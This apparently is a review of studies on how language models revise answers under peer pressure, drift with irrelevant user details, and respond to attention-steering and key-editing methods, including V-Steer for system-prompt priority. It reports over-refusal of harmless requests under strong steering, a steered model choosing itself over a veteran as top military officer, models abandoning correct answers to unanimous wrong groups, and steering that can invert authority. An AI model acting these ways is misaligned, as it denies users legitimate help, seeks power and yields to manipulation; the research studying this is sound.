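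The experiments used 2,500 questions and four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that became wrong (harmful revision) and the share of initially wrong answers that became correct (beneficial revision). Each arrow points from the value for a split group to the value for a unanimous one.

| Model | Harmful revision, split → all wrong | Beneficial revision, split → all correct |
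|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% → 95.5% | 55.6% → 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% → 79.6% | 44.0% → 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% → 61.3% | 24.4% → 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% → 18.4% | 3.2% → 5.0% |
| All four | 15.6% → 62.9% | 32.7% → 51.5% |

Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. Unanimous wrong answers raise harmful revision by 47 points, while unanimous correct answers raise beneficial revision by only 19.

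The size of this gap depends on a lopsided baseline. In the split group, three people gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the correct answer was already ahead. This would keep harmful revision low and beneficial revision high in the baseline. Qwen2.5-7B is the clearest case. It followed a unanimous group almost every time, whether the group was right or wrong, and looks easier to mislead only because the starting points differ. Comparing only the unanimous groups narrows the overall gap to 11.4 points (62.9% against 51.5%). Some of the remaining gap may reflect question difficulty, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge, because beneficial revision can only happen on questions the model first got wrong.

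The more robust finding is that the models don't distinguish good corrections from bad ones very well. Messages such as "I go with 12" and "I go with 16" have the same form and contain no reasons, so the model has to work out for itself which answer is correct. When it has just made a mistake, its own calculation is evidence against the true correction. The same difficulty can arise when a prompt corrects a fact that the model learned differently in training. The messages are at least identifiable as coming from other people, unlike an error planted in the model's own reasoning.

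Following the group can be reasonable, because six people who agree are usually better evidence than one quick attempt, but in this experiment half of the unanimous groups were wrong by design. A message like "Liz's fruit are peaches, so don't count them" would be a fairer test of whether a model can learn from a correction, because it contains something to check. The models are also somewhat unstable under any repeated questioning, and changed 25.3% of their answers even when all six people said they were unsure.

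### Does thinking again help?

Qu and colleagues tried two common remedies. In the first, they asked the model to think step by step in both rounds. In the second, they added a third round in which the model reflected on the conversation and could change its answer again.

| | Harmful revision, all wrong | Beneficial revision, all correct |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 63.9% | 52.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 36.5% | 32.5% |
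| Reflection | 41.2% | 33.4% |

Both remedies made the models less likely to revise their answers. Reflection reduced harmful revision by 36% and beneficial revision by 37%, in relative terms. Across all conditions, it reversed harmful changes more often than beneficial ones (47.9% against 29.8%), which suggests the models have some ability to tell them apart, but not enough to make reflection a reliable check.

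The step-by-step result is less clear. The models also reasoned in the first round, so they probably got different questions wrong than before. If reasoning fixed the easier mistakes, the remaining ones would be harder to correct, and beneficial revision would fall even if the model were just as open to correction. Qu and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the model keeps relying on the reasoning it wrote in the first round. With Elsa's problem, having written "5 + 7 = 12" would help the model resist six people who say 16, but having written "5 + 7 + 4 = 16" could make it keep the wrong answer.

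They also gave some of the people titles such as "team leader". Giving one person a title in a split group raised harmful revision from 15.6% to 20.6%. In a further test, increasing the number of titled people from one to five moved models toward the answer those people gave, by about 30 points when it was correct and 28 when it was wrong. They attribute this to authority, but everyone without a title gave the opposite answer, so each added title also meant one more person giving the titled group's answer and one fewer opposing it. The change in majority may therefore account for much of the effect.

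### Personal details that change the reasoning

Some chat systems store details about a user and add them to later prompts. The user may not notice, and the details may be irrelevant to the question. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such details change a model's written reasoning. They chose 422 questions with no single correct answer, about matters such as careers, money and family conflicts, and kept those where the user's identity shouldn't affect the answer. Elsa's problem would be of little use here, because any change that matters would show up as a wrong answer.

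The model answers each question in numbered steps, once without any added text and once after a line such as "I have a distinctive nose." Another model then assigns each step to one of 11 categories of values, such as "cultural respect and tradition". Each piece of reasoning becomes a sequence of labels, and drift measures how much two sequences differ. One of the two measures of drift lines up the sequences in order, counts the mismatches in the best alignment, and divides by the length of the longer sequence. If three steps are labeled A, A, A without the added line and A, A, B with it, the drift is 1/3.

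Two runs of the same prompt differ somewhat, so Fang and colleagues used that difference as the baseline for drift. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, meaningless additions such as "Uh," raised drift by 11%, which was not statistically significant. Personal details raised it by 30–50%, and accounts of major events such as a bereavement raised it by 78%. All four models they tested drifted more with personal details than with meaningless text, and being transgender and having a disability were usually among the details with the largest effects. Some of this drift may be appropriate, because raters were not always confident when they judged a detail irrelevant. But that probably doesn't explain all of it, since lines about noses and birthmarks also had an effect.

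A model can mention a detail without being influenced by it. Fang and colleagues tell human raters to count a detail as an influence only if it changes the reasoning, and to identify the earliest step that would be different without it. Acknowledging or repeating the detail isn't enough. For example, in Elsa's problem, a model could write "The user has a distinctive nose, which doesn't matter here" and then correctly add 5 and 7.

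The influence of added text is harder to spot when the model's reasoning doesn't mention it. One of their examples asks whether the user was wrong to ask a neighbor if her African children were adopted. Without any personal detail, the model answers yes. When the line "I describe myself as conventionally attractive" is added, it answers that the user was "not necessarily wrong". Its reasoning never refers to looks, so searching it for the word "attractive" would reveal no problem. But this example compares only one response with the line and one without it, and the verdict might also have changed if the model had answered the original question again.

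The same example shows a weakness in the measure. After training to reduce drift, the model answers yes again and its labels match the original sequence exactly, so drift is zero. But in one step the model now speculates that the user, given their attractiveness, may have "felt a need to assess the neighbor's family dynamics". This looks like influence under the rule for human raters, but the labels are too coarse to capture it. They are also somewhat unreliable, since different labeling models agreed on only 75–80% of the steps.

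Reducing a model's measured drift doesn't always make it less distracted. One type of training reduced measured drift in Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, but the share of its responses that human raters considered free of influence fell by 15 percentage points.

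## Raising the attention weights on an instruction

An experimenter can change the attention weights directly instead of adding or rewriting text. Researchers have mostly tried this on instructions, such as "Answer in French" placed before ten pages of English. Three methods, PASTA, SpotLight and InstABoost, use the same basic operation but apply it with different strengths and in different attention heads.

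### The three formulas

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, introduced PASTA. The user marks part of the prompt, and PASTA scales down the attention weights on everything else. If $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, the new weight is

$$A'_{ij} = \begin{cases} A_{ij}/C_i & \text{if } j \text{ is in the marked text} \\ \alpha A_{ij}/C_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

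where $C_i$ is the number that makes the new weights sum to 1. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.01, so a marked token counts for 100 times as much as before, relative to the rest. They do this only in selected heads.

*Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) introduces SpotLight, which raises attention to an instruction toward a target level, $\psi_{\text{target}}$. In every head of every layer, SpotLight measures the attention mass $\psi$ that each position places on the instruction. If $\psi$ is below $\psi_{\text{target}}$, it adds $\log(\psi_{\text{target}}/\psi)$ to the scores of the instruction's tokens before the softmax. Otherwise it leaves the scores unchanged.

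InstABoost, by Guardieiro and colleagues, is the simplest method. It adds the same constant $B$ to the attention scores of the instruction's tokens in every head and layer, however much attention they already get.

Adding a constant before the softmax multiplies a token's term in it, so all three methods multiply the instruction's side by some factor $M$ and then rescale:

$$\psi_{\text{new}} = \frac{M\psi}{M\psi + (1-\psi)}$$

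For PASTA, $M$ is $1/\alpha$. For SpotLight it is $\psi_{\text{target}}/\psi$, and for InstABoost it is $e^B$.

Suppose "Answer in French" receives 10% of the attention in some head. InstABoost with $M = 9$ (a $B$ of about 2.2) raises the instruction's weight from 0.1 to 0.9. The other tokens also total 0.9, so the instruction gets 50% after renormalization. PASTA raises the weight from 0.1 to 10, which gives 10/10.9, or about 92%. SpotLight with a target of 30% uses $M = 3$, which gives 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 25%.

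SpotLight misses its target because raising the instruction's term also raises the total it is divided by. Venkateswaran and Contractor derive the exact result, $\psi_{\text{target}}/(1 + \psi_{\text{target}} - \psi)$, which is never above the target when SpotLight intervenes. Guardieiro and colleagues give the same formula for SpotLight but wrongly describe it as enforcing a minimum, and this error affects one of their arguments, discussed below.

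The methods differ most in heads that start with very little or very much attention on the instruction:

| Mass before | PASTA, α = 0.01 | SpotLight, target 30% | InstABoost, M = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 23% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 92% | 25% | 50% |
| 40% | 99% | 40% | 86% |

SpotLight multiplies the attention weights on an instruction by the largest factor in heads that barely attend to it. InstABoost hardly changes those heads and mostly affects the ones that already attend to the instruction.

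Zhang and colleagues considered adding a constant to the attention weights after the softmax, but rejected it because a large constant would make the weights of all the marked tokens nearly equal. Their objection doesn't apply to SpotLight or InstABoost, because adding a constant to the scores before the softmax preserves the ratios between the marked tokens' weights.

### Some heads or all of them?

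PASTA first requires a search for suitable attention heads. Zhang and colleagues took about 1,000 training examples from each of several tasks, steered one head at a time, and ranked the heads by how well the model performed each task. They kept only the heads that ranked near the top on every task. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, so a search over four tasks takes about four million test runs. Each model needs only one search.

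Zhang and colleagues tested PASTA on LLaMA-7B and GPT-J, two small models that had no training in following instructions. One task gave the model a short biography and asked for the person's occupation in JSON, a structured data format. LLaMA-7B produced valid JSON 60% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 97% of the time with PASTA. Adding asterisks around the instruction in the ordinary prompt lowered the rate to 19%, and adding quotation marks lowered it to 5%, perhaps because such marks rarely signal emphasis in the model's training text. PASTA also did well when the researchers used it to emphasize new facts that contradicted old ones.

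On the same task, PASTA raised GPT-J's share of valid JSON from 29% to 92%, but the share of responses with the correct occupation fell from 25% to 19%. When Zhang and colleagues chose the heads using this task alone, 86% of GPT-J's responses were valid JSON and 79% had the correct occupation, so the choice of heads seems to matter a lot. They also found that steering all heads made LLaMA-7B worse at the JSON task than no steering, and they recommend steering 50 to 150 heads.

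Venkateswaran and Contractor found the opposite. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering a single head or layer often made the model worse at following instructions, and steering every head in every layer gave the best results.

The two findings are easier to reconcile given the difference in strength. PASTA multiplies the instruction's side by 100, which would leave almost no attention for the biography if done in every head. SpotLight uses a target of 10%, so the head in the example above, which already gives the instruction 10%, would stay as it was. A small increase in all heads may do less damage than a large increase in a few wrong ones. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) supports this. Its independent version of SpotLight performed significantly worse with a target of 30%, and the target it finally used was also 10%.

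With this mild setting, SpotLight helped all seven models that Venkateswaran and Contractor tested, which ranged from 3 to 72 billion parameters. The main test was IFEval, which uses instructions that a program can check, such as "write in more than 400 words". The share of prompts on which a model followed every instruction rose by 5 percentage points (Mistral-7B) to 11 (Qwen2.5-3B). Qwen2.5-72B improved from 49% to 55%, so the effect isn't limited to very small models. However, the researchers first had another model rewrite the prompts to separate the instructions from the rest of the request, and an ordinary user's prompt wouldn't have that separation.

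Venkateswaran and Contractor also tested five-turn conversations with the instructions only at the start. Over the conversation, accuracy fell by an average of 18% without steering and 9% with SpotLight. Repeating the instructions at every turn, a much simpler remedy, reduced the fall to about 5% without steering. They report that SpotLight still scored higher overall, and that combining the two worked better still.

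On HotpotQA, where a model must combine facts from two paragraphs and ignore eight others, SpotLight raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate of exactly correct answers from 52% to 58%. But the experimenters marked the two facts that the benchmark lists as relevant. This gives away less than capitalizing the answer itself, as in the letter-case study, because the model still has to combine the facts. The test shows that a model can benefit from more attention on the right text, but a user who doesn't know which text is right couldn't get this benefit.

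Raising attention with SpotLight helped most with instructions about format and structure, and had no clear effect on ones like "be supportive". This makes sense if a model fails the first kind because it attends to the instruction too little, and the second kind because it isn't good at being supportive.

### Instructions as competing rules

Guardieiro and colleagues have a theory of why boosting works and when it should backfire. It builds on Logicbreaks, a framework that treats a model as applying if-then rules. The model has a set of facts, attends to the rules whose conditions those facts satisfy, and adds their conclusions to the set. In the French example, the instruction supplies a rule like "if writing a reply, use French". The rest of the text supplies competing rules. Some conflict with the instruction, such as "if the passage is in English, continue in English". Others are needed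 for a good answer, such as "if the question asks for a date, give the date".

Suppose that $m$ instruction rules and $k$ competing rules apply at some step. Without steering, they all get equal attention. Adding $B$ to the instruction's scores gives each instruction rule $e^B$ times the attention of each competing rule. The model's facts then change as follows:

$$\tilde{s}_{t+1} = s_t + \frac{\mu e^B}{me^B + k}\sum_{\text{instruction}} \beta_i + \frac{\mu}{me^B + k}\sum_{\text{competing}} \beta_j + \varepsilon_t$$

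Here $s_t$ is a list with a 1 for each fact that holds and a 0 for each that doesn't, and each $\beta$ is one rule's conclusion, written as a list of the same length. The constant $\mu$ sets the size of the update, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a small error from attention to rules that don't apply. After the update, an entry of at least 2/3 counts as true and an entry of at most 1/3 counts as false.

Now suppose some misleading text tries to erase a true fact, by contributing $-\kappa$ to its entry. It has to pull the entry from 1 down to 1/3. If we ignore the small error, this requires $\kappa$ to be at least $\frac{2}{3}(me^B + k)/\mu$. Compared with no boost, the misleading text must therefore be stronger by a factor of

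$$\frac{me^B + k}{m + k}$$

With one instruction rule, four competing rules and $e^B = 9$, this factor is 13/5, or 2.6. The same factor applies to misleading text meant to make the model accept an unsupported fact, but the bound is different for misleading text meant to stop an instruction from taking effect.

The factor shrinks as competing rules accumulate. With 99 instead of four, it is only 108/100, or 1.08. In this framework, $k$ also grows by at least one with every step the model takes. Boosting should therefore help least when many rules compete, which is when an instruction is most likely to need it. However, the theory counts applicable rules, not words, so ten pages of English wouldn't necessarily make $k$ large.

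The competing rules include useful context, which boosting also weakens. In the example with four competing rules and $\mu = 5$, the rule "give the date" contributes 5/5 = 1 without a boost, which is enough to make its conclusion true. With $e^B = 9$, it contributes 5/13, or about 0.38, which is too little. With $e^B = 19$, it contributes about 0.22, and the conclusion counts as false. The model then answers in French and leaves out the date. In this example, any boost above a factor of 3.5 removes the guarantee that the date will appear.

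These results depend on strong assumptions. Every applicable rule must start with exactly the same score, and every other rule must score lower by a margin larger than $B$. Each rule must have a simple logical form, with a set of conditions leading to a conclusion, and the rules' conclusions must simply be added together. Guardieiro and colleagues checked the theory on a small network trained to do logical deductions. A larger $B$ meant that a misleading passage needed more repetitions to cause an error, while accuracy on clean problems barely fell, from 99.6% to 99.3%. This confirms the predictions in a system that nearly satisfies the assumptions. A real language model has many heads in many layers, and one token can carry part of the instruction and part of the context at once, so the theory is better read as an account of a tradeoff than as a way to calculate the right $B$.

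### Following the instruction and answering the question

The main comparison of the three methods uses the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the persona tasks, the instruction was to answer as if seeking power or wealth. In the emotion tasks, it was to express one of six emotions. In the question-answering tasks, it was to give correct answers to trivia questions and to questions that invite common misconceptions. In the toxicity task, it was to complete an offensive sentence politely. The table gives success rates in percent.

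| Method | Persona | Emotion | Question answering | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 16.0 | 4.3 | 59.0 | 5.0 |
| Instruction only | 86.0 | 69.3 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| Best activation steering | 58.5 | 52.7 | 59.0 | 48.0 |
| PASTA | 88.5 | 82.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| SpotLight | 79.0 | 92.7 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| InstABoost | 92.5 | 88.0 | 62.5 | 62.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from writing the instruction. On the emotion tasks, the instruction alone raises success from 4% to 69%, and InstABoost adds another 19 points. In one persona question, the model is asked whether a veteran or the AI would make a better top military officer. It still picks the veteran when given only the instruction, but picks itself with InstABoost.

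Guardieiro and colleagues' results don't quite support their claim that InstABoost always improves on the instruction alone and never harms it. InstABoost makes no difference on either question-answering task, and on toxicity it scores 62%, against 64% for the instruction alone. In gemma-7b-it, the only other model they tested, it scores 34% against 36% on open-ended questions about power. Both drops are well within the margin of error, so they don't show harm.

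The tuning may also partly explain the absence of harm. Each method's strength was chosen on separate validation examples, and for InstABoost the range of $M$ started at 1, which means no boost, so the tuning could turn boosting off on any task where it hurt. PASTA had a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.01 and SpotLight's target couldn't go below 10%, so neither could be turned off in the same way.

Some large differences between the methods don't show up in the averages. With the instruction to express joy, InstABoost succeeds 66% of the time and the best activation steering method 90%. For anger, SpotLight succeeds every time and InstABoost 78% of the time, but SpotLight's answers are much less fluent, averaging 1.16 compared with 2.00 for InstABoost on a scale from 0 to 2, as rated by another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. PASTA arguably does better than InstABoost for sadness, with a success rate of 92%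 and a fluency of 1.80, compared with 94% and 1.48.

Gemini also rated relevance, meaning whether the answer tries to address the question. The next table shows excerpts from several answers to "How do you define art?", with the model steered toward sadness.

| Method and strength | Part of the answer | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation steering, 0.4 | "Art can be a reflection of the pain, sorrow, and struggle" | 1 | 2 |
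| Activation steering, 0.6 | "a sense of loss that is a sense of grief" | 0 | 0 |
| SpotLight, target 20% | "a reflection of the human experience" | 1 | 2 |
| SpotLight, target 40% | "I am feeling a deep sense of sadness as I respond" | 1 | 0 |
| InstABoost, M = 3 | "it's supposed to be a way to express ourselves" | 2 | 2 |
| InstABoost, M = 19 | "a way to express the deepest, most profound feelings" | 1 | 2 |

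With too much SpotLight, the model mostly repeats its instruction and never discusses art, but the text stays readable. Too much activation steering makes the text incoherent.

The failed SpotLight answer came from a target of 40%, which is four times what SpotLight's authors use and higher than any setting allowed in the main comparison. The drop in relevance is real, but it is weak evidence of how SpotLight performs when used as intended.

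Guardieiro and colleagues explain the drop with a theorem that SpotLight can leave too little attention for the user's question. The theorem assumes that the instruction ends up with at least the target share of attention. But whenever SpotLight intervenes, its formula gives the instruction at most the target, so the theorem doesn't cover these cases. SpotLight's effect on heads that start with almost no attention on the instruction may explain the drop better. With a target of 40%, SpotLight raises a head's attention on the instruction from 0.1% to 29%, while InstABoost with $M = 19$ raises it to only 2%. Many such heads presumably do something unrelated to the instruction, like finding what the question is about, and SpotLight would disrupt them.

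InstABoost can also make a model focus too much on the instruction. When researchers asked a model instructed to be sad for the world's longest river, it sighed but named the Nile. With InstABoost, the part of the answer printed in the paper calls the river a reminder of everything lost and never names it. Such an answer could still score high on relevance, because the rating doesn't measure whether the answer is correct or complete.

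Over-focus can also make a model refuse too much. In one SpotLight experiment, the emphasized instruction was to decline requests about a list of harmful topics. Higher targets made the models decline more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones that sounded harmful. With PASTA, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B declined every harmless request in the test.

Each new method beats the older ones in its own authors' tests. PASTA clearly beat ordinary prompts in 2023, but it hardly improved on them in the SpotLight experiments, and SpotLight in turn did worse than the plain instruction on three of the four task types above. Differences in models and tasks could explain some of this, as could the effort researchers put into tuning their own method. The results are better evidence that attention steering can work than that any one version is best.

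### When the system prompt and the user disagree

The cases so far have involved one instruction to emphasize. In practice, a company that deploys a model often writes a system prompt, a set of rules that should take priority over what users ask. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a user's request conflicts with the system prompt. For example, the system prompt requires at least ten sentences, and the user asks for a blog post about Japan with fewer than five.

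Three open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters followed the system prompt in only 4–18% of these conflicts. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt helped a little, but never raised the rate above 32%.

Zeng and colleagues' method, V-Steer, changes value vectors instead of attention weights:

1. The model reads the prompt, and V-Steer notes the token it is most likely to write first.
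2. For each head, V-Steer calculates how much the system's instruction and the user's instruction each add directly to that token's score. A token's contribution depends on its attention weight and on how well its value vector, as the head writes it to the residual stream, matches the candidate token.
3. In heads where the user's instruction adds more, V-Steer multiplies the stored value vectors of the system's instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's instruction by 0.25.
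4. The model writes its answer using the changed vectors.

Unlike attention steering, V-Steer doesn't rescale the attention weights, so it doesn't take weight away from the other tokens. If the system's instruction has 10% of the attention in some head, with V-Steer it contributes as if it had 35%, while the topic of the blog post contributes as much as before. The attention weights in the first edited layer stay the same, so measuring only the attention mass there wouldn't detect the edit, even though the model's answer may be completely different.

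With V-Steer, the models obeyed the system prompt in 70–92% of the conflicts, with Llama-3.1-70B rising from 5% to 92%. Raising attention weights also works on this problem, though somewhat less well. A version of PASTA's reweighting, which Zeng and colleagues tuned with the same effort, reached 58–79%.

Attention steering was also 2.4 times slower. Fast implementations of transformers never store the full table of attention weights, but a method that edits the weights needs it at every step. V-Steer edits the stored values once and then generates text at normal speed. Venkateswaran and Contractor had measured a slowdown of only 3–33% for SpotLight, probably because their baseline didn't use a fast implementation either.

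In Llama-3.1-8B, steering the heads that V-Steer selected raised obedience from 7% to 84% in the simplest setting. Steering only the unselected heads left it at 5%, and steering a random half gave 59%. This is good evidence that the selected heads matter for the conflict, and it would be hard to explain if any large disturbance had the same effect. Steering all heads worked as well as steering the selected ones, but it raised the rate of repetitive, broken output from 0.02% to a still low 0.29%.

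The same calculation suggests why emphasis in the prompt had so little effect. Nearly the same heads increased the influence of the user's instruction whether or not the prompt included the sentence "You must always follow this constraint".

V-Steer does less well on IHEval, a broader benchmark in which the conflicts look more like real use. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score from 11% to 38%, and to 48% when the prompt also explained which instructions take priority. Without steering, the model scored 56% when the instructions didn't conflict. Steering combined with this explanation did about as well as a method that trains the model on such conflicts, slightly better on three models and worse on a fourth. V-Steer didn't help when the conflicting text came from a tool's output, such as a retrieved document, but the two tool tasks are a poor test of steering because the model scored only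 8% and 0% on them even without a conflict.

V-Steer also needs the conflicting words as input, and the experiments mostly took these from the benchmarks. Treating the whole system prompt as one side and the whole user message as the other worked nearly as well in most of the simple conflicts. It did much worse on IHEval, where Qwen2.5-32B's score fell from 64% to 47%. This is expected, because a user's message usually contains the task as well as the conflicting request, and this simpler version weakens both. On MMLU, a general knowledge test with no conflicts, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 66% to 58%. Weakening the user's message by a quarter instead of three quarters reduced the loss to two points, with 61% obedience in conflicts.

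Steering can also do harm when the system and user instructions agree. In that case, V-Steer lowered the average IHEval score by only two points, but it lowered the scores on two tests of resisting manipulation by eight or nine. A deployed system would therefore need to detect a conflict before steering.

The largest models in these experiments, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, date from 2024, and none of the models writes a long chain of thought before answering. Results for InstABoost exist only for models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. V-Steer may need changes to work on reasoning models, because it chooses heads by looking at the first token of the output. In a reasoning model, that token would often be part of a stock opening like "Okay", which is little indication of whose instruction the model will follow.

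V-Steer strengthens whichever text the experimenter chooses, whether or not it comes from a legitimate authority. Zeng and colleagues illustrate this with prompts in which a CEO and an intern make conflicting demands. Llama-3.1-8B initially followed the CEO in 42% of the simple cases, but in 15% after they strengthened the intern's words and weakened the CEO's.

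## Making a model use a corrected fact instead of the one it remembers

Sometimes a prompt contradicts what a model learned in training, and the user wants the model to answer from the prompt. CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues published in 2022, provides invented facts for testing this. Zhang and colleagues used it to test PASTA, their method of scaling down the attention weights on all unmarked text, and later work on attention steering kept their format. One prompt says that "previously" Kevin Garnett is a professional basketball player and that "currently" he is a professional baseball player. It ends with "Kevin Garnett is a professional", which the model has to complete.

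The experimenter highlights (marks for steering) the sentence with the new fact. The main score, efficacy, is the share of items where the model gives the first token of the new answer a higher probability than the first token of the old one. A paraphrase score is the same measure on reworded questions.

Li and colleagues tested five open-weight base models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Without steering, the models' efficacy was only 38–55%, meaning they preferred the old answer about half the time. In *PRISM-Δ* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026), three instruction-tuned models still got 32–45% of the items wrong.

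Some of these errors may come from the prompt rather than from memory, because its first sentence states the old fact and a model can copy "basketball" from there.

PASTA raised efficacy from 58.5% to 99.6% in LLaMA-7B and from 42% to 99% in GPT-J. It did about as well when Zhang and colleagues chose the attention heads without CounterFact examples. Putting three worked examples in the prompt raised LLaMA-7B's efficacy to 87%, but its paraphrase score stayed at 50%, presumably because the examples taught the model how to complete only one form of question.

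### SEKA: changing the keys

PASTA edits the table of attention weights, so it can't use fast implementations such as FlashAttention. Li and colleagues' method, Spectral Editing Key Amplification (SEKA), works with these implementations because it instead changes the key vectors, which are an input to the attention computation.

SEKA first has to find out how a token's key changes when the token becomes relevant:

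1. GPT-4o writes 100 pairs of unrelated sentences, with a question about each sentence. One sentence says that a portfolio manager allocates capital across equities and bonds.
2. The model reads this sentence alone, then after a question about what the manager allocates, and then after a question about a climate model. Each time, SEKA records the key vectors of the answer, "capital", in every head.
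3. For each head, SEKA stacks the keys from the sentence alone into a matrix $H$ and those from the relevant question into $H^+$, and computes $\Omega^+ = H^\top H^+/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits $\Omega^+$ into directions ranked by how much they contribute. SEKA keeps the top ones. They define a projection $P^+$, which keeps the part of a vector that lies along these directions and removes the rest.
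4. The keys from the irrelevant question give a second projection, $P^-$, built from the lowest-ranked directions.
5. SEKA selects the heads where the keys differ most between the relevant and the irrelevant question. These are mainly in the middle and later layers.

When a user highlights text, SEKA replaces the key $k$ of each highlighted token in the selected heads with

$$k' = k + \frac{g^+P^+k + g^-P^-k}{2}$$

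The gains $g^+$ and $g^-$ set the steering strength. On CounterFact, the best $g^-$ was zero for all five models, so only $P^+$ had any effect.

In the first section's example, "red" had the key (2, 0, 0, 1) and "car" had the query (2, 0, 1, 0), which gave a score of 2. Suppose $P^+$ keeps only the first component, $g^+$ is 2 and $g^-$ is 0. The key becomes (4, 0, 0, 1) and the score rises to 4, so the term for "red" in the softmax becomes about 7.4 times as large. A query of (0, 0, 0, 2) gives the same score as before because its first component is 0. The boost therefore depends on the query, whereas InstABoost adds the same constant for every query.

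The edit can also make a token attend to "red" less. For a query of (−1, 0, 0, 0), the score falls from −1 to −2. This may be why the best gain is occasionally negative, as it was for Gemma3-12B on one task.

Li and colleagues also tried random directions in place of the learned ones. Efficacy on CounterFact still reached 86–96% in four of the five models, but only 63% in Gemma3-12B. Most of the improvement on this task therefore doesn't depend on finding directions that represent relevance, though the learned directions mattered more on some other tasks.

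### What PRISM-Δ changes

A direction can rank high in $\Omega^+$ simply because it is common to most keys, whether or not the token is relevant. PRISM-Δ tries to exclude such directions by decomposing a difference:

$$\Omega_\Delta = \frac{H^\top(H^+ - H^-)}{n}$$

Here $H^-$ holds the keys from the irrelevant question. Any direction that contributes equally after both questions cancels out. In Qwen3-4B, the top directions of different heads had an average similarity of 0.25 under SEKA's calculation and 0.07 under the new one, about the same as random directions. Ge and colleagues take this as a sign that the shared directions are gone. The low similarity is consistent with that, but it would also appear if the new directions were pure noise.

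PRISM-Δ also gives every head a weight, $w = \log(1 + e^{D-\delta})$, instead of selecting heads with a cutoff as SEKA does. $D$ is the average distance between a head's keys after the relevant and the irrelevant question, and $\delta$ is a tuned constant. The aim is to use weak heads at reduced strength, but the reduction is slight. In Qwen3-4B, $D$ averages 0.137, and the chosen $\delta$ on one task is 0.08. With these values, an average head gets a weight of 0.72, and a head with no sensitivity to relevance ($D = 0$) gets 0.65.

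Setting all the weights to 1 lowered accuracy on that task from 92.4% to 91.4%. That change would also make the steering nearly 40% stronger unless Ge and colleagues retuned the gain, so the drop may have little to do with how the weights differ between heads.

A variant, PRISM-ΔV, amplifies the value vectors as well, so highlighted tokens contribute more information once a head attends to them. It didn't improve efficacy on CounterFact in any of the five models, and in Gemma3-12B it lowered efficacy from 98.9% to 93.4%. Ge and colleagues can't explain this failure and recommend changing only the keys by default.

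### Accuracy, time and memory

The methods have two other test tasks in common. In BiasBios, the model reads a biography and names the person's occupation, with the highlight on the first sentence, which usually states the occupation. In Pronoun Change, the model rewrites a biography with "they" instead of "he" or "she", with the highlight on the instruction.

The table gives average scores in percent over the same five models, from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families. It also includes AdaSEKA, a version of SEKA that blends projections learned from four datasets to suit each prompt. The overhead figures are for Qwen3-8B, compared with running it unsteered. Ge and colleagues measured the overhead of the PRISM methods on different hardware from that used for the other methods.

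| Method | CounterFact | BiasBios | Pronoun Change | Extra time | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 44.4 | 84.5 | 85.0 | – | – |
| Asterisks around the text | 53.1 | 87.7 | 85.5 | – | – |
| PASTA | 82.7 | 88.3 | 84.3 | 187% | 84% |
| SEKA | 98.8 | 91.1 | 94.3 | 5% | under 1% |
| AdaSEKA | 97.6 | 91.1 | 96.9 | 49% | 56% |
| PRISM-Δ | 98.9 | 91.8 | 96.5 | 26% | under 1% |
| PRISM-ΔV | 97.3 | 91.3 | 96.0 | 27% | under 1% |

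SEKA and PRISM-Δ are practically tied on CounterFact, where their largest difference in efficacy is eight of 5,000 items. PRISM-Δ's lead on Pronoun Change comes mostly from Gemma3-4B, which scores 89% with it and 82% with SEKA. PRISM-Δ also reduces the variety of the text less than SEKA does. On BiasBios, a measure of variety in Qwen3-4B's word sequences fell from 4.64 to 3.68 with SEKA and to 4.13 with PRISM-Δ.

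PASTA does much worse here than in its original tests, with an efficacy of 97% in Qwen3-4B but only 68% in Gemma3-12B. Its scores on Pronoun Change aren't comparable with the original ones, because Li and colleagues changed the metric. The old metric gave full marks to an empty reply because it contains no "he" or "she".

The run-time overhead doesn't include preparation. PASTA's search for heads took about two hours per model, compared with one or two minutes for SEKA's selection. But SEKA and PRISM-Δ also need their gains tuned for each model and task. PRISM-Δ's best gain ranged from 1.1 to 6 on CounterFact but was never above 0.3 on Pronoun Change. Someone who highlights a sentence in an ordinary chat wouldn't know which value to use.

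Adding asterisks takes almost no extra work and gives about half of SEKA's improvement on BiasBios. With Qwen3-14B, it does slightly better than SEKA on that benchmark (90.9% against 90.3%). It helps much less on CounterFact. Neither team compared steering with deleting the sentence that contains the old fact or telling an instruction-tuned model to use the current one, which are the most obvious alternatives.

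CounterFact is also an easy test once someone has highlighted the right sentence. Only two answers count, and one of them is in the highlighted text, so a model that simply favored highlighted words would score close to 100%. To test whether the model had incorporated the correction, one could ask about something that follows from it, such as whether Garnett plays with a bat.

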